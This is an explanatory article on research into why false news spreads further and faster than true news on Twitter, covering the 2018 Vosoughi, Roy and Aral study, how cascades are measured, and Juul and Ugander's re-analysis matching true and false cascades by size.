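# Why false news spreads faster than corrections online: the Vosoughi, Roy and Aral findings and later evidence

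## How the spread of a story is measured

Researchers who study false news online ask how far and how fast it travels on social media, who passes it on and what slows it down. The best-known result comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), who traced fact-checked stories on Twitter (renamed X in 2023) over roughly the platform's first decade. In *The spread of true and false news online*, they reported that false stories reached more people than true ones, and reached them sooner. They compared false stories with true ones, not with corrections, though many people retell the result as a race between a lie and its correction. Jonathan Swift described such a race in *The Examiner* in November 1710, when he wrote that "Falsehood flies, and Truth comes limping after it". To understand how the two comparisons differ, one needs to know what researchers count when they say that a story has spread.

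### Stories and cascades

A story, or rumour, is a claim that circulates online, whether true or false. Vosoughi and colleagues counted any assertion on Twitter as a story, whether it appeared in text, a photo or a link to an article, and whether a newspaper or a private person posted it. A post is one user's message containing the claim. A repost (formerly called a retweet on Twitter) passes on someone else's post. A cascade is one original post and the tree of reposts that descends from it.

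One story can have many cascades. If ten people post the same claim independently and nobody reposts it, the story has ten cascades of one user each. If two people post it and each post draws 100 reposts, the story has two fairly large cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues had about 126,000 cascades, but these came from only 2,448 stories. Because cascades of the same story tend to behave alike, the researchers widened their margins of error. The usual measures describe cascades, but a story that thousands of people post independently can reach a large audience without producing one big cascade.

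### The shape of a cascade

The simplest measure is size, the number of users in a cascade, including the original poster. Depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, counted in steps from the original post. Maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one step from the original post.

Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of users in a cascade, counted in steps along the tree. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) introduced the measure to distinguish two ways a post can become popular. In a broadcast, a great many people take the post directly from one source, as television viewers do. In viral spread, each person passes the post to a few others, who pass it to a few more.

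Structural virality is the average number of steps between each pair of users in a cascade. A cascade of five users has ten pairs. If Ana posts and four people repost directly from her, the cascade is a star. Ana is one step from each reposter, and the reposters are two steps from each other because they connect only through her. The four distances of 1 and six distances of 2 add up to 16, so the structural virality is 16 divided by 10, or 1.6. If Ben instead reposts from Ana, Carla from Ben, and so on to the fifth user, the cascade is a chain. Four pairs are then one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart. These distances add up to 20, so the structural virality is 2.0.

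The two values are close with five users, but the gap widens quickly as cascades grow. The table also includes a star and a chain of 100 users each, and an example from the supplement to Vosoughi and colleagues' paper in which two users repost at the first step, four at the second and one at the third.

| Cascade | Size | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
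| Chain | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Mixed tree | 8 | 3 | 4 | 2.54 |
| Star | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1.98 |
| Chain | 100 | 99 | 1 | 33.67 |

The structural virality of a star-shaped cascade stays below 2, however large the star becomes. Goel and colleagues wanted a measure that would barely change when a broadcast merely got bigger. Depth alone was unsuitable because a huge broadcast with one long, thin branch is deep without being viral in any ordinary sense. Average distance from the original poster can also mislead, because a post might pass through a long line of obscure accounts before a celebrity shares it. Nearly everyone in the cascade is then far from the origin, even though most of them got the post from the celebrity. Structural virality has a similar flaw, since two large stars joined by a long path score high. Goel and colleagues treat it as an empirical question whether such shapes occur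 often enough to cause trouble.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion cascades of links on Twitter from 2011 and 2012 and found that popular links mostly did not spread through long chains of reposts. Even image and video cascades with 10,000 reposts or more had a median structural virality below 3. News was a partial exception, with a median that rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 users to somewhat under 8 in the largest ones. Since structural virality is partly tied to cascade size for news, a group of stories with larger cascades may look more viral for that reason alone.

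The researcher Johan Ugander suggested to Stanford News (2021) that the shape of a story's spread could have a practical use. If false stories did travel through unusually long chains, a platform could warn users about any story that had come through such a chain, without first finding out whether it was true.

### Who reposted from whom

Size and speed rest on firmer data than depth, breadth and structural virality. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines a cascade as a list of the users who took part and the time each one joined, which is enough to calculate size and speed. The other three measures also require the links between users, which Twitter did not supply. Its data attached every repost to the original post, so the chain of five in the example above would have looked exactly like the star.

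Researchers have to infer who got a post from whom. Vosoughi and colleagues used the record of who followed whom. Suppose Ben reposts Ana's post and Carla reposts it later. If Carla follows Ben but not Ana, they assumed that she got it from Ben. If she follows Ana, they linked her to Ana, even if she also follows Ben. Goel and colleagues instead linked her to whichever account she follows had posted the item most recently, which is Ben if she follows both. The same reposts can yield a flatter or a deeper tree depending on the rule, and nobody can check which rule is right.

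DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, tested how much such choices matter. They took some 28,000 of the cascades from Vosoughi and colleagues and rebuilt each one 100 times per setting, drawing every link at random but favouring sources with many followers or a recent repost. In cascades of more than about 100 users, fewer than one in five of the links that appeared in either the old or the new trees appeared in both. Giving more weight to recent reposts made the trees deeper, narrower and more viral. DeVerna and colleagues do not say that their trees are more accurate, since there is no true record to compare them with. They point out that the follower rule has become harder to defend, because half or more of the posts in X's main "For You" feed now come from accounts the user does not follow.

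Their test pooled true and false stories, so it doesn't show whether a different method would shrink the gap between the two. An error that affects both groups equally would leave the gap roughly unchanged. Still, the test is a good reason to trust findings about size and speed more than findings about depth or structural virality.

### Infectiousness, and a curve with a long tail

Infectiousness, written R, describes the process that produces a cascade's size and shape. It is the average number of further reposts that one repost causes. If ten reposts lead to five more, R is 0.5. The idea comes from epidemiology, where R is the average number of people one patient infects. When R is above 1, each round of reposting is larger than the last, and the cascade grows until it runs short of new people. When R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the cascade stops.

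Goel and colleagues split R into two parts, the number of people to whom a typical user can pass a post and the chance that each of them passes it on. R therefore depends on the network as well as on the appeal of the post. A cascade can be large even when R is below 1, because one account with millions of followers can reach a large audience in a single step. Since R applies at every step, a modest difference in R can also build up into a big difference in cascade size. This is how Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, could suggest that true and false news differ mainly in infectiousness.

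Most posts are never reposted. The average cascade in the data of Goel and colleagues had 1.3 users, or three reposts for every ten original posts. Even among fact-checked stories, which had at least attracted some attention, DeVerna and colleagues counted 84,221 cascades without a single repost, about two thirds of the total. Fewer than a quarter had three or more users, the minimum for cascades of the same size to differ in shape. A few cascades had tens of thousands of users, and because these can shift the average, it is a poor summary of the whole collection.

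Researchers usually plot cascade sizes as a curve called the complementary cumulative distribution function (CCDF). The horizontal axis gives a cascade size, and the height of the curve gives the share of cascades larger than that. For the links that Goel and colleagues studied, about 0.025 per cent of cascades, or one in 4,000, were larger than 100, and roughly one in 100,000 were larger than 1,000. Both axes are normally logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the value by ten, because the large cascades would otherwise be invisible.

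To compare false with true stories, researchers draw a curve for each. If the false curve is higher at 1,000, a larger share of false cascades passed 1,000 users. This difference doesn't describe the typical cascade, which in both groups may be a post that nobody reposted. The far right of each curve requires caution because it is based on very few cascades, and because a group with more cascades in total will tend to contain the largest one simply by having more chances.

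Vosoughi and colleagues measured speed as the number of minutes each cascade took to reach a given size or depth, and averaged these times separately for true and false cascades. The average time to reach 1,000 users leaves out every cascade that never reached that size, so the claim that false stories reach 1,000 people sooner applies only to the small minority of cascades, true or false, that did.

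### Three comparisons

People who cite this research often run together three quite different questions.

One question is whether a false story spreads further or faster than a true story about something else. Vosoughi and colleagues made this comparison but not the other two. Their true stories were claims that fact-checkers had investigated and confirmed. They were not rebuttals of the false stories in the sample, and mostly concerned other events. A difference between the two groups might come from falsity itself or from something that tends to accompany it, such as the subject or how surprising the claim is.

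To measure whether a false story spreads faster than its own correction, a researcher has to follow two messages about the same claim and record when the correction appeared as well as how far it went. Swift had this comparison in mind, since he went on to complain that by the time people "come to be undeceived, it is too late". The data from Vosoughi and colleagues cannot answer this question. They found stories through replies that linked to a fact-checking site, but they did not count replies as part of the spread. They also excluded every original post that linked directly to such a site, because they wanted to study claims that were still unverified. The comparison therefore left out the most recognisable corrections on Twitter.

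A correction that appears under a false post may slow the post's spread even if the correction itself doesn't spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* examines this effect for Community Notes, which are corrections that X users write and that appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. It applies the same measures of depth, breadth and structural virality to posts that received a note, and compares the results with an estimate of how those posts would have spread without one.

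The size of a cascade is the number of users who posted or reposted a story, and no cascade measure shows whether they believed it. Vosoughi and colleagues assumed that a plain repost generally signals agreement, so they left out replies and reposts with added comments, but they did not test the assumption. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) disputes it, arguing that people share news for much the same social reasons that they gossip, and that many who pass on a striking false story may not care much whether it is true. The paper does not measure how common such indifference is, but its argument does show that a large cascade is poor evidence of many believers. The count also leaves out people who read a false story and believe it but never repost it.

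## The 2018 Twitter study

The study grew out of the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Deb Roy, a media scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his doctoral student Soroush Vosoughi were shut in their homes for part of the manhunt and followed events on Twitter. Roy told Robinson Meyer for *The Grim Conclusions of the Largest-Ever Study of Fake News* (2018) that they read a lot of both true and false information. Vosoughi changed his doctoral topic to online rumours, and the two later joined Sinan Aral, a management professor at MIT, to compare true and false stories across all of Twitter. MIT News reported that Twitter supported the research and gave the team access to its full archive. Roy was Twitter's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017.

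### From verdicts to cascades

The researchers first downloaded the archives of six fact-checking sites (Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, TruthOrFiction, Hoax-Slayer and the urban legends pages of About.com) and converted each verdict to a five-point scale. They counted a story as false if it scored 1 or 2, mixed if it scored 3, and true if it scored 4 or 5. When two sites had examined the same story, they agreed at least 95 per cent of the time, and no site rated a story true that another rated false.

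Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a co-founder of FactCheck.org, still objected to the scale because her site looks at context and does not label claims simply true or false. She was speaking to the Associated Press, and Talking Points Memo ran the AP report in March 2018 as *Study: 'Fake News' Sped Through Twitter Six Times 'Farther, Faster' Than Truth*.

Next the team searched Twitter's archive from September 2006 to December 2016 for English-language posts that linked to any of the six sites. They found about 500,000 and kept those that replied directly to someone else's post. If a user replied to a post about a miracle cure with a link to Snopes, for example, the link showed which story the post belonged to and how Snopes had rated it.

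Some replies link to an article that has little to do with the post they answer. To remove these, the researchers used software to score how closely the article's headline matched the post. They discarded matches below 0.5, accepted those above 0.9 and inspected the rest by hand. This removed 10,331 of roughly 158,000 cascades.

Searching through replies finds only posts that someone answered, so the team also searched the archive for other original posts containing the same links, images or text. They collected all the reposts and rebuilt the trees using the record of who followed whom. They could still miss a user who made the same claim in different words. Rosenfeld, Szanto and Parkes (2020), who used the same data in *A Kernel of Truth*, list missing cascades among the data's limitations. They also write that the team removed everything posted after the fact-check appeared, a step the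 study's own supplement does not mention.

After the team removed automated accounts, about 126,000 cascades remained, involving some 3 million people and 4.5 million posts and reposts. The paper gives the period as 2006 to 2017, but the earliest cascade dates from October 2008 and the latest from December 2016. The abstract also calls the 126,000 cascades "stories", a slip that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy repeated in *The Truth About False News* (2018). The table gives the main counts from the supplement and averages calculated from them.

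| | False | True | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 1,699 | 490 | 259 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 24,409 | 19,287 |
| Share of cascades with at least one repost | 39% | 25% | 21% |
| Largest cascade (users) | 46,895 | 1,649 | 23,228 |
| Greatest depth | 24 | 12 | 19 |
| Users, counted once per cascade | 3,525,344 | 202,348 | 307,043 |
| Average users per cascade | 43 | 8 | 16 |
| Average users per story | 2,075 | 413 | 1,185 |

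### How far the two groups spread

False cascades scored higher than true ones on every measure. The top 1 per cent of false cascades, about 830, reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, according to Vosoughi and colleagues, while true cascades rarely reached more than 1,000. "People" here means users who posted or reposted the story. The largest false cascade had fewer than 47,000 users, well below the upper figure.

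True cascades took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 users, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. The deepest 0.01 per cent of false cascades, only eight of 82,605, went eight steps deeper than true cascades did. Vosoughi and colleagues write that true cascades never went deeper than 10 steps, but their supplement lists one with a depth of 12.

Two stories about Donald Trump show the kind of material the study covered. Meyer reports that about 1,300 people shared a story that Trump had lent his plane to a sick child, which Snopes found mostly true, while roughly 38,000 shared an invented obituary of a cousin who had begged voters not to elect him. Vosoughi told the Associated Press that one of the three false stories that travelled furthest claimed an episode of *The Simpsons* had depicted a Trump presidency in 2000. Most people would call many of these stories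 rumours or jokes. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who studies political communication at Oxford, told Meyer that showing untrue content spreads faster than true statements "is a bit different" from showing that false news spreads faster than true news.

These are extremes. About 61 per cent of false posts and 75 per cent of true ones were never reposted. To test whether the groups differed, the team used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between two distribution curves. For size, depth and breadth alike it was 0.134, exactly the gap between the shares of false and true posts that got at least one repost. By this measure, the groups therefore differ most at the first repost, rather than among the giant cascades that drew the headlines.

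The size of the average difference depends on the kind of average used. The mean number of users per cascade is 43 for false stories and 8 for true ones, but much of that fivefold difference comes from a few huge cascades. Vosoughi and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the sizes, which gives huge cascades much less weight. Their figures imply that false cascades were about 34 per cent larger, close to the 35 per cent that the Associated Press reported. This difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, after allowing for cascades of the same story behaving alike. That is reasonable evidence of a real difference, but much weaker than the paper's p-values of almost zero suggest, because the standard form of the test treats every cascade as independent.

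True and false cascades also overlap too much on these measures to tell which kind a single cascade is. Rosenfeld and colleagues had poor results when they used size, depth and similar features to predict whether a story was true. They did better with their own method, which looked for small recurring patterns in the cascade trees.

Political falsehoods spread most. They reached more than 20,000 users nearly three times as fast as other false stories reached 10,000, and 63 per cent of false political posts drew at least one repost, against 26 per cent of false posts on other subjects. True stories also did better when they were political, and 37 per cent of true political posts drew a repost, a higher share than for false posts on other subjects. Politics made up slightly more of the true cascades (39 per cent) than of the false ones (33 per cent), so a surplus of political stories cannot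 explain falsehood's lead. Vosoughi and colleagues report the same lead in all seven of their subject categories, but the tables in the supplement separate true from false only for politics and for all other subjects combined.

### Seventy per cent more likely

Vosoughi and colleagues also estimated that a falsehood was 70 per cent more likely than the truth to be reposted. They used a logistic regression, which models how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a repost happened on each of 3.7 million occasions. The model controlled for the original poster's number of followers, number of accounts followed, account age, level of activity, and whether Twitter had verified the account. With these held constant, falsehood multiplied the odds of a repost by 1.7075. Verification of the original poster's account multiplied the odds by more than 4.

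Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 70 per cent increase in the odds of a repost would raise a 1 per cent chance to 1.7 per cent, so for rare events the probability also rises by about 70 per cent. The proportional increase is smaller for common events. A 20 per cent chance would rise to 30 per cent, half as much again, and a 50 per cent chance would rise to 63 per cent, about a quarter more. Vosoughi and colleagues do not give the underlying repost rate, but the fit statistics in the supplement imply that reposts made up at least a sixth of the occasions, so the increase in probability must have been somewhat smaller than 70 per cent.

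The comparison group also combined true and mixed stories, so it was broader than the usual retelling suggests. It is also unclear what counted as an "occasion". The supplement describes occasions as impressions that could have led to a repost, but doesn't explain how the team identified the ones that didn't. Twitter's data recorded who reposted something, but not which followers read it without reposting.

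All five controls describe the account, so the model cannot separate the effect of a post being false from the effect of its being political, funny or alarming. The team separately examined whether false stories were more novel and stirred stronger emotions.

### The accounts behind the cascades

Meyer reports that the researchers had expected people who spread falsehoods to be popular and well connected. Instead, compared with people who spread true stories, they had fewer followers, followed fewer accounts, posted less, had joined more recently and were less often verified. These differences were slight, according to the supplement, but all of them should have favoured the truth. A bigger starting audience therefore doesn't explain falsehood's lead in this sample.

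A few accounts started a large number of cascades. One started 4,717 false cascades, nearly 6 per cent of all false cascades, while the most active source of true cascades started 928. The Daily Herald reported that Aral declined to identify the first account because of Twitter's conditions for sharing the data.

Bots, or automated accounts, were an obvious possible explanation for the spread of false news in 2018, when American politicians were investigating Russian influence campaigns. The team ran every account through BotOrNot, a program that scores from 0 to 1 how likely an account is to be a bot. They excluded the 13.2 per cent of accounts that scored 0.5 or more from the main analysis. When they added the bots back, true and false cascades grew by similar proportions, and false stories still spread further. The result also held when they excluded every cascade started by a bot, and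 when they used a different detection program. They concluded that false stories spread further because humans, not robots, are more likely to spread them.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the result depends on which accounts one counts as bots. The team also tried stricter cut-offs and wrote that all their findings still held. False stories did keep their lead, but it shrank a great deal. With a cut-off of 0.4, which removed 27 per cent of accounts, their lead in average size (again averaging logarithms) fell from about 34 per cent to about 9 per cent. With a cut-off of 0.3, it fell to about 5 per cent. Neither of these smaller leads is clearly distinguishable from zero once the margins of error allow for cascades of the same story. Still, the shrinkage doesn't prove that bots created the gap. The cut-off of 0.3 removed more than half of all accounts, many of which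 must have belonged to real people, and the largest false cascades remained far larger than the largest true ones.

Dave Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, pointed out to Meyer that bots could have spread true and false stories alike over the ten years as a whole, even if somebody used them to push propaganda near the end. Vosoughi agreed that the team had not studied how the role of bots changed over time.

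### One cascade or the whole story

Readers usually miss the paper's early finding that a larger share of false stories had between 1 and 1,000 cascades, while a larger share of true stories had more than 1,000. Some true stories therefore appeared in more than 1,000 separate posts. Nearly all the well-known findings compare individual cascades, which can give the wrong answer about which story reached more people.

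Suppose that 1,200 people independently post a true story. A thousand of them get no reposts and the other 200 get ten each. Four people post a false story, and one of them gets 1,999 reposts while the other three get 99 each. If nobody takes part in more than one cascade, the totals are as follows.

| Story | Cascades | Largest cascade | Average cascade | Total users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,200 | 11 | 2.7 | 3,200 |
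| False | 4 | 2,000 | 575 | 2,300 |

Any comparison of cascades would put the false story far ahead, even though 900 more people shared the true one. News of an earthquake might spread like the true story, because thousands of people hear of it elsewhere and post about it without reposting anyone.

In the actual data, this reversal did not happen on average, because the two groups had almost the same number of cascades per story, 49 for false stories and 50 for true ones. The average false story therefore involved 2,075 users and the average true one 413, which is the same fivefold lead as in average cascade size. At most 24 of the 490 true stories can have had more than 1,000 cascades, since there were only 24,409 true cascades altogether.

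A few very widely shared false stories may account for much of the gap between these averages, and the supplement contains no totals for individual stories. The search for copies also relied on identical links, images and text, so it would have undercounted any story that people told in their own words. Undisputed public events would be undercounted the most, but the sample contains hardly any of them.

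### The stories that nobody checks

Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so the true stories in the study's sample are ones that looked as if they might be false. Meyer notes that the study omits the message celebrating Barack Obama's re-election, for many years the most reposted in Twitter's history, because no fact-checker needed to confirm that he had won. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the findings but objects to the summary that falsehood "almost always" beats truth on social media. He writes that the study compares debunked stories with confirmed ones.

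It is unclear which way this choice of stories biases the result. Leaving out elections, deaths and football scores removes many of the most widely shared true posts, which makes true news appear to spread less widely than it does. But it also removes a vast number of routine true statements that nobody reposts, which has the opposite effect. Among false claims, fact-checkers are more likely to pick up those already spreading, and a large cascade is more likely than a small one to attract a reply with a fact-checking link.

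Vosoughi and colleagues anticipated the objection and assembled another sample without the fact-checkers. They ran a program that detects emerging stories on English-language posts from June to December 2016, and stopped it when it had found 300. They then discarded 131 that were not rumours or that one of the six sites had already examined. The remaining 169 stories had 13,240 cascades. Three students at MIT and Wellesley College, unaware of one another, looked the stories up on the web and rated them true, false or mixed. All three agreed on about 90 per cent of the stories.

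False cascades were again larger, deeper, broader and more viral. Where the students all agreed, the gap between the size curves was 0.131, almost the same as in the main data. About 30 per cent of those false posts drew a repost, compared with 16 per cent of the true ones. The cascades were much smaller than in the main data, however. The largest false one in the whole sample had 1,565 users and the largest true one had 128.

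This answers one version of the objection well. If false news's lead had come from the editorial habits of six websites, or from using replies to find posts, it should have shrunk or disappeared when the team dropped both. Rosenfeld and colleagues also take the repeated analysis as evidence that the finding is sound.

The second sample also leaves out undisputed news, such as an election result, because the program looked for rumours and the team discarded anything else it caught. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may favour stories that had spread enough for people to notice. It also covers only seven months, dominated by an American presidential election, and 169 stories are a small number from which to generalise about a platform. Both samples support a claim about contested stories, but they can't show whether false news spreads better than the ordinary output of newspapers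 and broadcasters.

### "Six times faster"

The popular version of the study is that lies travel six times faster than the truth. The Associated Press opened its story with almost that claim, but further down it reported the actual measurement, that a false story took about 10 hours to reach 1,500 users and a true one took about 60. Roy publicly warned that people had "over-interpreted" the research, which applied most clearly to the small set of stories that fact-checkers had examined. The next day *The Guardian* printed "Lies spread six times faster than the truth on Twitter", as Daniel Engber recounts in *Sorry, I Lied About Fake News* (2022).

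Scholars have described the study just as carelessly. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), an academic survey, states that false information reaches "the same number of people" six times faster, as if the ratio held for any number. The business school MIT Sloan was more careful in its own announcement, which kept the figure of 1,500 people. *MOSAIC* (2025), which simulates a social network with language models as users, cites the study as evidence that misinformation in general spreads faster than factual content among humans. It then reports that its simulated users shared factual news more, which it says contradicts the human results. Those results concern contested stories, so they are a poor benchmark for news as a whole.

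That figure matters because the ratio varies with the point at which it is measured. At a cascade depth of 10, it was about 20. Few cascades came close to 1,500 users, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that only 4 per cent had at least 25.

The evidence on true cascades is especially limited. No true cascade in the main data had more than 1,649 users, so every true cascade behind the 60-hour figure was almost finished when it reached 1,500 and gained fewer than 150 users after that. Many of the false cascades that passed 1,500 were still growing toward several thousand users or more. Part of the sixfold difference may come from timing small cascades near their end and large ones while they were still growing. The students' sample cannot settle this, because none of its true cascades came close to 1,500 users.

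Among contested stories on Twitter that reached 1,500 users, the false ones got there about six times faster on average. Poynter (2018), which covers journalism, cited reactions to the study as an example of how often the media fail to convey such research accurately.

The study did not measure whether a falsehood spreads faster than its correction, so the slogan does not describe that comparison either. The study's supplement does mention a similar comparison by Zeng, Starbird and Spiro (2016), who followed Twitter posts during a hostage crisis and found that posts denying rumours spread faster than posts affirming them.

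## True and false stories that reached equal numbers of people

Vosoughi and colleagues listed reach, speed, depth and breadth as separate ways in which false stories outdid true ones. Jonas Juul, then at Cornell University, and Johan Ugander of Stanford suspected that these differences were mostly one difference measured several times. Their 2021 *PNAS* paper, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, used the same Twitter data to compare false and true cascades that had the same number of users. Like the 2018 study, it compared false stories with true ones, not with their corrections.

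### Why large cascades are deep and broad

Ugander told Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a story with many readers "has to spread either broadly or deeply, or both". For example, if a cascade has 1,001 users and no step has more than 100 of them, the 1,000 reposters must occupy at least ten steps. If the cascade is only one step deep, that step must contain all 1,000. Large cascades are usually both broad and deep, because each extra repost may lengthen a chain or widen a step. This applies to petitions, football scores and pictures as well as rumours.

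A difference in the size of cascades can therefore look like a difference in their shape. Suppose that cascades of 10 users have an average depth of 2 and cascades of 1,000 users an average depth of 6, whether the story is true or false. If 10 per cent of false cascades and 1 per cent of true ones are large, the average depth is 2.40 for false cascades and 2.04 for true ones. A researcher who compared only these averages would conclude that false stories travel through longer chains, even though false and true cascades of the same size have the same average depth.

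The same problem arises when researchers measure the effect of a correction, because a note that only makes a cascade smaller also tends to make it shallower. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* uses a version of structural virality that adjusts for cascade size.

### Matching true cascades with false ones

Juul and Ugander first repeated the original analysis and also found that false cascades were larger, deeper, broader, more viral and faster than true ones. Then, for each true cascade, they randomly picked a false cascade of the same size. They discarded any cascade without a match and compared the two matched groups.

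The differences in depth, breadth and structural virality almost disappeared when true and false stories that had reached the same number of people were compared. Stanford News reported that Ugander and Juul found that if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, it was not possible to tell which was which from how they spread.

The difference in speed also disappeared between true and false cascades of the same final size. Matching them by size avoids comparing the speed of small cascades near their end with that of large ones still growing. Juul told Engber that false news's greater reach seemed fundamental, and that its speed, depth and breadth might follow from that reach.

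The matched comparison, however, leaves out much of the full data. The largest true cascade had 1,649 users, so larger false cascades, including those behind the 2018 headlines, could not be matched. About three quarters of true posts drew no reposts, and a post without reposts has no shape to compare. That leaves roughly 6,000 pairs with reposts, most of them small. Very few true cascades reached 1,500 users, so matching can't determine whether cascade size fully explains the sixfold difference at that size.

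Errors in the inferred trees are also a bigger worry here than for the 2018 study. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues warn that the potential for error grows with cascade size. Random errors in the links tend to blur real differences between groups, so they could make the trees of true and false stories look more alike than they were.

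Some evidence suggests that a difference in shape remains. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a story was true using only the structure of its sharing tree, without any text, times or user identities. It did better than predictions based on size and depth alone, so it had probably found something besides size. But Engber reports that other researchers tried and failed to build automatic fact-checkers based on the 2018 findings. Any difference in shape is too subtle for the usual measures to detect.

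### Petitions, videos, pictures and news

Comparing cascades of the same size can still reveal a substantial difference in their shape. Goel and colleagues had reported that petitions spread on Twitter through deeper and more viral cascades than videos, pictures and news. When Juul and Ugander matched cascades from the same data by size, the differences among the four kinds of content persisted.

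Cascade trees differ more between a petition and a picture than between a true story and a false one, perhaps partly because people pass petitions and pictures on in different ways. In *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?*, Cheng and colleagues (2018) studied 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook. Some were pictures that users could reshare with one tap, and another was the Ice Bucket Challenge, in which people filmed themselves being drenched with iced water and nominated friends to do the same. They could tell such ways of spreading apart by the structure of the cascades. On Twitter, true and false stories both spread through the same repost button, so it is not very surprising that their trees look alike.

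### What the re-analysis did not refute

In March 2022 the reporter Kai Kupferschmidt wrote in a *Science* feature that the 2018 study had not accounted for a bias in how it chose stories, and that the difference in speed and reach disappeared once Juul and Ugander controlled for it. Engber posted a screenshot on Twitter and said the famous result was wrong. Within hours Kupferschmidt realised that he had misread Juul and Ugander's paper, and *Science* issued a correction. Juul told Engber that he has to clear up the same misunderstanding almost every time he presents the work.

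Juul and Ugander's re-analysis used the same fact-checked sample, so it has the same limitations in how the stories were chosen. It also could not show that false and true stories have equal reach, because the researchers matched the cascades by size before comparing anything else. In the unmatched data, false cascades were still larger.

Some university publicity was also easy to misread. Stanford News wrote that fake news "didn't spread more broadly or more deeply than real news", which is true only for cascades of equal size. Across the whole sample, false cascades were broader and deeper.

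### Why infectiousness disappears at equal size

Juul and Ugander concluded that true and false news probably spread by much the same process and differ mainly in infectiousness, R. A simple model explains why a more infectious story would not produce a differently shaped tree from a less infectious one that reached the same number of people.

Suppose that each user in a cascade, including the original poster, independently causes a random number of further reposts, and that this number follows a Poisson distribution (a standard distribution for counts of independent events) with a mean of R. The probability that a user causes exactly k reposts is then e⁻ᴿ × Rᵏ ÷ k!, where k! (k factorial) means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1.

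To get the probability of a whole tree of n users, multiply these terms together, one for each user. The n factors of e⁻ᴿ combine into e⁻ᴿⁿ. The powers of R add up to n − 1, because everyone except the original poster is somebody's repost. If the users' repost counts are k₁, k₂ and so on up to kₙ, the probability of the tree is proportional to

Rⁿ⁻¹ × e⁻ᴿⁿ ÷ (k₁! × k₂! × … × kₙ!)

R appears only in the first two factors, which depend on the number of users but not on how they are arranged. In a comparison of two trees of equal size, these factors therefore cancel, and only the factorials remain.

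Three users can form only two trees, a chain and a star. In the chain, the original post leads to one repost, which leads to another, so the counts are 1, 1 and 0 and the product of their factorials is 1. In the star, the original post leads to both reposts, so the counts are 2, 0 and 0 and the product is 2. The chain is therefore twice as likely as the star, whatever the value of R.

| | R = 0.2 | R = 0.8 |
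|---|---|---|
| Probability of a three-user chain | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| Probability of a three-user star | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Chains as a share of three-user cascades | two thirds | two thirds |

Raising R from 0.2 to 0.8 makes cascades of three users more common but doesn't change their mix of shapes. For cascades of any given size, R doesn't affect the mix of shapes, so it doesn't affect depth, breadth, structural virality or anything else calculated from the tree alone. The trees don't include the times of reposts, so the model alone doesn't explain why the difference in speed disappeared. That explanation also requires people to take about as long to repost a true story as a false one.

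In their talk *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul, Strogatz and Ugander described simulations of two standard models of contagion, with 30,000 cascades for each setting. In the independent cascade model, each user who shares a post has one chance to pass it to each contact. With unlimited contacts, this gives the Poisson case above. In the SIR model, from epidemiology, users keep passing the post on until they lose interest. Within each model, cascades of equal size had the same mix of shapes at both values of R.

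Juul and colleagues explained the SIR result by counting events. In any cascade of four users, someone passes the post on exactly three times, and all four users eventually lose interest. R affects how likely those events are, but the cascade's shape depends on their order and on who is involved, which R does not affect.

The two models differ at equal size. Among three-user cascades, chains and stars are equally common in the SIR model, while chains outnumber stars two to one in the Poisson model. So if false stories spread by a different mechanism, such as relying much more on a few accounts with huge followings, comparing cascades of equal size could have revealed it. True and false cascades of the same size look alike, which is evidence against such a difference but doesn't prove that the mechanisms are identical.

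The cancellation is only approximate on a real network. The probability of a tree also depends on how many followers saw the post and ignored it, which can differ between two trees of the same size because accounts have very different numbers of followers.

### How a small difference in R becomes a large one in reach

If R is below 1 and stays the same at every step, one original post leads to R reposts on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. The average cascade size is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − R). If people become about 6 per cent more willing to share a story, so that R rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the average cascade doubles from 10 users to 20.

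This amplification is strong only when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.10 to 0.15 is a much larger proportional increase, but the average cascade grows only from 1.11 users to 1.18.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the difference on Twitter. False stories averaged 43 users per cascade and true ones 8, which correspond to R values of about 0.98 and 0.88. By this estimate, false stories needed only about 11 per cent more reposts per user to reach five times as many people per cascade.

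These values are averages over very uneven behaviour, and the Poisson model fits the details badly. With R at 0.98, it predicts that about 38 per cent of false posts would get no reposts, but 61 per cent got none. Most posts got few or no reposts and a small number spread widely, so the 11 per cent does not measure how much more a typical user wanted to share a falsehood.

### Reducing the urge to share

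If false stories spread mainly through hubs (accounts with many followers), a platform could show posts from those accounts to fewer people. Ugander told Stanford News that neither this nor his idea of warning users about long chains would work well, because both would slow true and false stories equally. He compared shutting down a hub to closing concerts and sporting events during an epidemic.

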